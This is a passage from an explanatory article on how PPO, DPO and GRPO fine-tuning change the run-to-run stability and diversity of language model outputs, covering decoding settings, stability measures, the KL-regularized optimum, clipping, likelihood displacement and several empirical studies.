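# How fine-tuning with PPO, DPO or GRPO changes the run-to-run stability of language model outputs

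## What does run-to-run stability mean, and how is it measured?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most systems make each choice partly at random, so asking the same model the same question twice can produce two different replies. Run-to-run stability is how closely such repeated replies agree. It matters to anyone who acts on a single reply or ranks models by their test scores. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times. On one set of questions, the top prompting strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so someone comparing a single run of each would fairly often have picked the wrong winner.

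After a model's first, long round of training on text, developers usually fine-tune it before release, which means training it further towards a narrower goal. PPO, DPO and GRPO are among the methods they use most, and all three shift probability towards responses that people or an automatic checker favour. Whether the model then repeats itself more, as one would expect, depends a good deal on what is compared between runs, because the wording of a reply can become more consistent while its score does not, or the other way round.

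### How a model picks its words

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 rounds.

The decoding settings determine how each token is picked. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities of the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes this as putting all the probability on a single token. In principle, the output then doesn't vary between runs.

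Temperature adjusts the token probabilities before sampling. The software divides every logit by the temperature T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more probable tokens, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. No temperature above zero removes a token altogether, so truncation methods are used to exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that top-p is attractive because this set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when the probability is more spread out.

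Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The settings change them as follows, with figures rounded:

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Small amounts of randomness add up over a long reply. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a sampled reply of 200 tokens would match the greedy output only about 13% of the time. Many differences are harmless, such as one synonym replacing another. But each token depends on the ones before it, so a single early change can lead the model to work through a calculation differently.

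Users of the newest commercial models often cannot change these settings. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when they call Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. According to a post in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling parameters either, with exceptions such as GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. Experiments on decoding therefore rely heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run at any temperature.

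### From base model to fine-tuned model

A base model has learned only to predict text, and its continuations drift off topic. The online RLHF Book, by Nathan Lambert, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation starts with George W. Bush's name, followed by lists of dates, an unrelated treaty and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, produces only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

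Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a model that continues text into one that responds to prompts. Developers collect example prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, just as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. The model learns to answer the question, keep to the format and then stop. SFT gives it no examples of responses to avoid.

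Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a model on its own responses. In the procedure Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model responds to a batch of prompts, and a reward model, usually a second network trained on human comparisons, scores each response. The optimizer then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely. The expected score comes from another network, the value model, which predicts the final score at each token. "Proximal" refers to a limit on the size of each step, so the objective stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

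Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled to show which response people or another model preferred. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, measured against the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its standard version, samples no new responses during training. Lambert stresses that DPO pursues the same goal as PPO with a reward model, and papers often call both "RL". Strictly, DPO is preference training and not reinforcement learning, because the model learns from a fixed collection of texts, many of which other models may have written, rather than from rewards for its own responses.

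Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples responses during training, as PPO does, but drops the value model. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and each gets a reward. Training makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced the method for mathematics and used it to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO is often used with verifiable rewards, which are based on checking a response against a known answer or running unit tests on its code. Many such training runs also leave out the KL penalty.

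None of these pairings is required. PPO can run on verifiable rewards and GRPO on a reward model, and developers commonly apply several methods in sequence, starting with SFT. A finished "GRPO model" and "DPO model" may therefore differ in data, reward and starting point as well as algorithm. Isolating the effect of one stage requires comparing the same model just before and just after it.

### What varies, and what it varies across

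"The same answer" can mean many things, as one school mathematics problem shows. A boy has signed up for ten karate classes for $60, and his parents will not sign him up again if each class he attends costs more than $10. How many can he miss? The answer is 4. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the problem to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. With greedy decoding, it answered 4. When they sampled 128 replies at temperature 1, 89% were wrong, including answers of 1, 9, 10 and 16.

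Two of those wrong replies, one ending in 9 and one in 10, have different final answers but the same score of zero. Two replies ending in 4 could differ in meaning, if their reasoning differs, or only in wording. The greedy reply got to 4 by subtracting a price of six dollars from ten classes, and it earned the same mark as a sound derivation would have. Replies with identical wording also have the same meaning, answer and score (given a consistent marker), but replies that match in meaning, answer or score can still differ in wording.

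Measures of stability also differ in what changes between runs. Sampling variance is the spread across repeated samples from the same model, with the same prompt and settings. Decoding sensitivity is how much the outputs or the average score shift when the settings change. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 72.0% over sampled runs. GPT-4-Turbo went from 84.5% to 83.8%, so the gap between the two models grew from 1 point under greedy decoding to about 12 under sampling.

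Even greedy runs, which should be identical, can differ. Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as widely at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in some cases more widely. One possible cause is tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency across identical runs and robustness to rewording as distinct properties. A system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" has a robustness problem, even if it always responds the same way to the same prompt. *Signal and Noise* (2025) documents that training a model twice from the same recipe produces two slightly different models, because the random starting weights and the order of the data both affect the result.

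The question of whether PPO, DPO or GRPO makes a model more stable is mainly about how much its outputs vary across repeated samples and decoding settings. Hardware effects, rewording the prompt and retraining matter mostly because they can affect the same measurements.

### Measures for each kind of variation

Edit distance is a simple measure of how much wording differs between runs. It is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one reply into another, divided by the length of the longer reply. Rabanser and colleagues average this over all pairs of runs to compare AI agents' sequences of actions, and the same calculation works for words. An average of zero means that every run was identical.

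A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can also measure token entropy, without repeated runs. If the candidate tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The 60/30/10 split in the table above has an entropy of 1.30 bits, which drops to 0.86 at temperature 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding. However, token entropy doesn't measure how much the choice of token affects the rest of the output. A model that gives "so" and "thus" similar probabilities has high entropy at that point, but will finish the sum the same way with either word.

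Semantic entropy measures how much replies vary in meaning. Researchers sort the replies into groups with the same meaning, often using a second model as the judge, and then apply the entropy formula to the groups' shares of the total. The judge's mistakes in grouping affect the result, which is a drawback for long replies that agree on most points and differ on one.

Answer entropy applies the formula only to final answers, ignoring the reasoning. Ten runs of the karate problem that gave 4 six times, 9 three times and 10 once would have an answer entropy of 1.30 bits. Ten runs that all gave 9 would have an answer entropy of zero, even though 9 is wrong.

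Measures of score stability have to take correctness into account. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and each run scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the run-to-run variance of the score is p(1 − p). This variance is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Rabanser and colleagues convert it into a consistency score, 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A model that always fails a task therefore gets the maximum consistency score of 1, as does one that always succeeds.

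Two further measures, pass@k and pass^k, describe success over several attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, 2026). With p = 0.5 and three attempts, pass@k is 87.5% and pass^k is 12.5%. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores fall two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. Pass@k is useful to a developer who can test every attempt and keep one that works. For someone who delegates a task and won't check the result, pass^k is the better measure.

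Both have to be estimated from a finite number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k as the share of all possible sets of k of those runs that contain at least one success. With five successes in ten runs, 10 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 91.7%. The paper also warns that a perfect record does not establish a success probability of one. A model that succeeds on each run with probability 0.9 gets ten out of ten about 35% of the time.

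### Why a better model can be less repeatable

Variances of independent questions add up, so the arithmetic for one question carries over to a whole test. With 100 questions and p = 0.5 on each, the variance of the total is 100 × 0.25 = 25, and the standard deviation, its square root, is 5 points. Other cases follow the same way:

| 100 questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | pass^3 |
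|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 on every question | 10 | 3 | 0.1% |
| p = 0.5 on every question | 50 | 5 | 12.5% |
| p = 0.9 on every question | 90 | 3 | 72.9% |
| Half always right, half always wrong | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Training that raises a model's score from 10 to 50 on such a test also makes the score less repeatable. Further training from 50 to 90 brings the deviation back down to 3. The model in the last row gets the same total every time but answers half the questions wrong. So a drop in the run-to-run deviation after fine-tuning can mean that the model has become more accurate, or that it repeats the same answers more often, including some wrong ones. Readers need to see the accuracy as well as the deviation to tell which.

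The second and last rows have the same average, and a single run of each could look the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a test score into prediction noise, which comes from rerunning the model on a given question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The variance is all prediction noise in the second row and all data noise in the last. Rerunning the model in the last row changes nothing, but a fresh set of 100 questions from the same source would move the score by about 5 points. The usual leaderboard error bar depends only on the overall accuracy and the number of questions, so it is identical for both rows and cannot measure run-to-run stability.

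Changing the temperature can reduce one kind of noise while increasing the other. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature made reruns agree more, but the score remained about as uncertain an estimate of the model's ability.

In real tests, the variation is about as large as expected. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centric models, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The most variable benchmark had just 100 questions, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points and a maximum of 4.2, below the calculated ceiling of 5. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Wang recommends calculating the variance for each question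 and then averaging, instead of comparing a few total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and p = 0.5, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

The ceiling can also be used to check published numbers. It is about 1.4 points for the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, but Song and colleagues report deviations of 1.86, 3.20 and 1.74 points for three sizes of Qwen2 with sampled accuracies of 14%, 37% and 72%. The deviation rises and then falls as accuracy grows, much as p(1 − p) does. However, independent draws on the full set of questions could not produce values that high, so something else must have varied between the runs, perhaps a factor that pushed many questions in the same direction. Retraining has this effect because a new training seed can make a model better or worse on whole groups of questions, and the errors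 then no longer average out. Wang therefore restricts the simple formula to resampling.

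## Why would PPO, DPO or GRPO make outputs more alike?

An exact formula describes the model that PPO with a KL penalty, or DPO, would produce if training worked perfectly. In many common cases, this ideal model gives less varied answers than the model it started from. The formula also shows which differences between runs should disappear and which should remain. Real training only approximates this ideal, and PPO, DPO and GRPO depart from it in ways that often make outputs even less varied.

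### The ideal trade-off between reward and drift

The usual objective is the model's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model writes response y, π(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over the new model's responses, so the objective is

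Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

To find the best π, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works this out with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the rule that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

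r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the ideal model takes each response's old probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from this same formula, which is why DPO and KL-penalized PPO have the same ideal result on paper.

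Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z. If response A's reward is d higher than response B's, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(d/β). If their rewards are equal, the factor is exp(0) = 1, so training leaves the odds unchanged whatever β is.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one tempting wrong answer, C. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The ideal model then depends on β as follows:

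| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.30 bits |
| β = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 1.46 bits |
| β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 1.33 bits |
| β = 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0.007% | 0.81 bits |

A stays three times as likely as B in every row. The answer entropy rises before it falls because the reference model's most likely answer was wrong, and a little training only makes the answer probabilities more even. Only the ratio of reward to β matters here, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from experiments with different reward scales are therefore not directly comparable.

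### How a modest majority becomes near-certainty

A reward model is usually fitted to people's preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response A to response B is exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]. If 60% of people prefer A, the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by 1.5^(1/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model wrote A and B equally often, the ideal model writes A about 98% of the time that it writes either one.

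Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version: each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer it. The operation is the same as temperature scaling, with β in place of T and shares of the vote in place of token probabilities. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. With a reference model that is indifferent between the two responses, the results are:

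| People who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | ~100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | ~100% |

Slocum and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to wording. If people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the ideal model still picks one nearly every time. This happens only if people slightly prefer one synonym and β is small. An exact tie stays a tie, as the top row shows, and at β = 0.1 a 52% majority grows to only 69%.

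The result also depends on how often the reference model produced each output. If it produced B nine times as often as A, a 60% majority for A at β = 0.1 would raise A's share to 87%, compared with 98% if it had produced both equally often.

Whether this sharpening is a fault depends on why raters disagree. If they hold different views, a model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time misrepresents them. But some disagreement comes from raters' mistakes, and sharpening then filters out errors as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues make this point about the public comparison data they trained on, where raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the disagreement is probably noise.

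### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates on one or a few responses even though others would be just as good. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the KL constraint helps prevent mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that, under common settings, the best possible solution to the KL-penalized problem is collapsed. If so, more computing power, better data or a better optimizer would not help, because they would only bring the model closer to that solution.

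The argument follows from the odds formula and depends on two conditions. The first is that β is small compared with the differences in reward. If two responses start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response exp(100) times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits. The second is that several responses earn the same reward but have very different probabilities under the reference model. The ratio of their probabilities then stays the same at any β, so a correct answer that was rare relative to another correct answer remains so.

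When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which response the trained model favors. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the likelier response earns 0.75 and the rarer one earns 1, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model. The two become equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability, or 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13. In their simulation, the preferred response switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, consistent with this value.

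Tied rewards count as collapse here only because GX-Chen and colleagues define variety as giving every high-reward response a high probability. When rewards are tied, training leaves the correct answers' probabilities relative to one another unchanged. If a model writes one correct answer 99 times for each time it writes another, it inherited that ratio from its reference model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that the ideal model cannot become deterministic because it gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but it holds even when a response has a probability of one in 10^43, which is too small for anyone sampling the model to ever see it. For run-to-run stability, the size of the probability therefore matters far more than whether it is zero.

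Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes. The algebra supports the second explanation. The negative of the KL divergence equals the model's entropy plus the average log-probability of its responses under the reference model, so the penalty includes a bonus for variety, with weight β. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that without such a term, when rewards are right-or-wrong, every way of dividing the probability among correct responses is equally good, including giving all of it to one. Slocum and colleagues establish a narrower point, that β sets both the bonus for variety and the pull towards the reference model, and that the bonus is small at the usual values of β.

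A network may also be unable to spread its probability over every correct response without writing some wrong ones, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then pushes it towards a narrow solution. Suppose the reference model has 100 correct responses at 0.1% each, with the other 90% of its probability on wrong ones. One trained model spreads 98% evenly over the correct responses and is wrong 2% of the time. Another writes the same correct response every time. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 2.16 and 6.91. At β = 0.01 the varied model has the higher objective, but below about 0.004 the repetitive one does, because its extra two percentage points of accuracy outweigh its larger KL penalty.

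GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-penalized runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most cases it was 1, which the base model was more likely to produce.

The formula predicts less concentration than this. Because the two answers tied, their ratio should have stayed the same, and no run that started with 1 as the favourite should have ended with 2 as its only answer. Something in the training process must have added to the concentration.

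Training may make outputs more alike by favoring the correct answer that was already more likely. A simple model with one adjustable logit for each of the answers A, B and C in the first table illustrates this. A plain gradient step on the average reward changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, here 0.4. A's logit rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and B's by only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. After a step of size 1, A is 3.4 times as likely as B instead of 3 times, although both were correct. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back, but only weakly when β is small. Chance also matters, because the correct answer that happens to be sampled more often in a finite batch gets more reinforcement, which could lead some training runs to favor B instead. Real networks share their parameters across all responses, so they won't follow this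 arithmetic exactly.

### PPO and the ceiling on rare tokens

PPO's limit on each update applies to individual tokens. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled the response, and let A now stand for the advantage, or how much better the result was than expected. For each token, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average of

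min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the token is 20% more likely than before. If it is negative, the objective stops improving once the token is 20% less likely. Taking the minimum means the limit applies only to changes that would improve the objective, so a token that has moved the wrong way still gets its full correction.

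A limit in percentage terms restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO*, a 2025 paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens that both deserve reinforcement. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the push stops, while one at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. The limit resets with each new batch of responses, so the rare token can keep rising. But at 20% a round it would need 22 rounds to get from 1% to above 50%, counting only rounds in which the model samples it.

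*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks, describes the result as a feedback loop. Rare tokens gain little from reinforcement, so entropy falls and the model samples fewer unusual continuations. Common continuations then receive even more of the reinforcement.

However, the lower limit has the opposite effect. Once a rare token has lost 20% of its probability, the limit stops training from pushing it down further, which keeps it from vanishing within a few steps. Park, Kim and colleagues separated the two effects mathematically in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025), then checked them by training copies of one model that differed only in their limits. In a single matched update with real rewards, the upper limit lowered token entropy about three times as much as the lower limit raised it.

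The proof by Park and colleagues assumes that one token usually holds most of the probability. This is realistic for a trained model. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before reinforcement learning, and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from random weights, which make all tokens about equally likely, entropy stayed roughly constant. *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports that the tokens outside the clipping limits are mostly improbable ones, and that entropy under clipping can rise or fall sharply. Clipping therefore strongly tends to lower entropy at the usual settings, but it doesn't always do so. PPO can also include an entropy bonus, which Schulman and colleagues offered as an option.

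### DPO and the probability that goes elsewhere

DPO replaces the reward with the votes themselves. For a pair with preferred response w and rejected response l, it minimizes the loss

−log σ( β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each training step raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

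With enough labels on every pair, the ideal model minimizes the loss, so a 60/40 split leads to the 98% calculated above. But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, which is equivalent to a unanimous vote. For such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice, limited training and the influence of other pairs stop the gap from growing forever.

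The loss also measures only that gap. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each begin with a probability of 10%. If the preferred one falls to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%, the preferred one is now ten times as likely as the other, and the loss at β = 0.1 improves from 0.69 to 0.58. But the model now produces the preferred response half as often. The lost 14.5 percentage points have gone to responses outside the pair, for which there is no preference data. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

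Where does the probability go? Consider four candidate tokens, of which training pushes down only one, and again give each its own logit. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the favourite gains most. With a step size of 1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% | 1.20 bits |
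| After pushing down token 4 | 80% | 14% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.90 bits |
| After pushing down token 1 | 60% | 28% | 11% | 1% | 1.39 bits |

Token 4 already had almost no probability, but pushing it down added ten points to the most likely token, mostly at the expense of tokens 2 and 3. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to misapplied gradient ascent, the step that makes an unwanted response less likely. In the last row, pushing down a common token instead spreads the probability out.

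DPO should therefore make outputs more alike when the rejected responses were already unlikely, which is often the case if another model wrote them. When the rejected responses come from the model itself and include its usual habits, the same loss can increase variety. In both cases, raising the probability of the preferred response also has its own effect. When displacement makes outputs uniform, the model may be repeating text that people did not prefer.

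### GRPO and the unanimous group

GRPO uses PPO's clipped term, so the ceiling on rare tokens applies to it as well. It averages the term over the tokens of a group of responses to one prompt and, in its original form, subtracts a KL penalty. What differs is the advantage, which each response gets by comparison with its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take eight responses, two of them correct with a reward of 1 and six wrong with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

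| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight responses get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software typically adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The *DAPO* system discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only groups whose rewards differ.

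With an accurate checker, GRPO pushes the model towards correct answers when a group mixes right and wrong responses, and the push ends when every response is correct. After that, the reward does nothing to bring back other answers. The model also learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. Eight copies of one mistake and eight different mistakes both give zero signal, so a model with a fixed wrong answer will keep it unless training on other questions changes it. About 99% of groups of eight are mixed when the chance of success is 50%, but only 8% are when it is 1% or 99%, so questions near either extreme rarely provide a signal.

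Less common correct methods are at a disadvantage here too. Suppose the model solves a problem by one method 20% of the time and by another 5% of the time. The common method appears in 83% of groups of eight and the rare one in 34%, so the common one is reinforced far more often. A rare success gets a larger advantage when it is the only success in its group, which partly compensates. The checker also can't distinguish good reasoning from luck, so a reply like the one that subtracted dollars from karate classes would get the same +1.73 advantage as a proper solution.

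Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores from a reward model. If two responses score 0.51 and the other six score 0.50, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as they were for right and wrong answers. In the ideal formula, a gap of 0.01 should count a hundredth as much as a gap of 1. GRPO instead pushes at full strength even when the responses in a group are nearly equal in quality, though some versions omit the division.

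*DAPO* drops the KL penalty, as many such training runs do, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Without the penalty, the model is no longer pulled back towards its old mix of correct answers, so any drift among answers that earn the same reward can continue.

### Predictions for unequal, tied and noisy rewards

When answers differ clearly in reward, the higher-reward answer should take nearly all of the probability once β is well below the reward gap, so repeated runs should agree more in their final answer and their score. Accuracy should also rise if the reward is right, but if it is wrong, runs should agree just as strongly on an incorrect answer.

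Answers with equal rewards should keep their old proportions, apart from some drift in real training. How often ties occur depends on the kind of reward. A checker that gives 1 to every correct solution makes them all tie, however they are worded, so the ideal model would give the same answer each time but still vary its explanation. A reward model hardly ever gives two texts exactly the same score. With β = 0.01, a difference of 0.05 between two phrasings multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by 148. Training on a reward model should therefore reduce variation in wording and meaning more directly than training on checkable answers does.

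The effect of noise in the rewards depends on whether it averages out. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of disagreements over cultural values. In some PPO-style runs, they reversed the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. If the reward model treated the 45% case as a 55/45 split, a model that started evenly divided would still end up choosing the majority side 88% of the time at β = 0.1. Across their training set-ups, the models shifted increasingly towards the trained side.

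*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a checker that makes mistakes. Without a KL penalty, training leads to all-correct responses if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and to all-wrong responses if it accepts wrong answers more often. The language model becomes consistent in both cases. With a KL penalty, training settles at a stable mixture of right and wrong answers, so some disagreement between runs remains.

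Token entropy can fall even when the rewards are random. Park and colleagues found this in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained with both clipping limits at 0.2, even with a KL penalty in the objective. Random rewards give every response the same expected reward, so the ideal model is the reference model and training should change nothing. When they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones.

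## Do repeated samples become more alike after preference training?

In most controlled comparisons, a model's repeated responses to the same prompt become more alike after PPO or DPO, at least in meaning. The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the model's original variety. In the case with the most detailed measurements, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than preference training did.

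### PPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared two versions of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on summarizing Reddit posts. The first version was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The second was a copy of the first, trained further with PPO using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries per post from each version at temperature 1, for 500 posts.

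The study measured variety in three ways. For wording, it counted how many of the word sequences in the 16 summaries were distinct. For meaning, it used Sentence-BERT, a network that converts texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The meaning score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of summaries. For logic, it used another network to classify whether sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted each other. The PPO version scored much lower on wording and meaning, but the logical measure showed no meaningful difference.

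This comparison isolates the effect of the PPO stage, because the two versions differ only in that stage. Its usual summary, that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) reduces diversity, is too broad. In initial experiments on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and PPO. They suspected this was because their measures suit short texts and the PPO models tended to write longer responses.

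Kirk and colleagues also tried four values of the KL penalty coefficient β, from 0.01 to 1, and found that higher values gave less varied and generally worse summaries. This is surprising because a larger β should usually keep the trained model closer to its reference model and so preserve more variety. The training runs probably didn't reach the ideal solution that the formula describes, so raising β in a real PPO run is not a dependable way to keep outputs varied.

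Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) includes the base model in its tests of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It measures how much better a language model predicts one response after being given other responses to the same prompt. If the responses are all alike, the later ones are easy to predict. By this measure, variety fell at every step, from the base model to SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. All three drops were statistically significant in tests specified in advance. The prompts included open-ended instructions, a kind of task on which Kirk and colleagues had found no drop. Variety also fell among responses of matched length.

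### Do scores vary less too?

More similar text does not necessarily mean steadier scores. Song and colleagues measured the scores directly, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and copies of it that another team had trained further with DPO and five related methods. These included KTO, which learns from single responses labeled good or bad, and SimPO, which drops DPO's reference model. They sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, drawing 16 responses per question on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, 32 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 128 on each of GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval.

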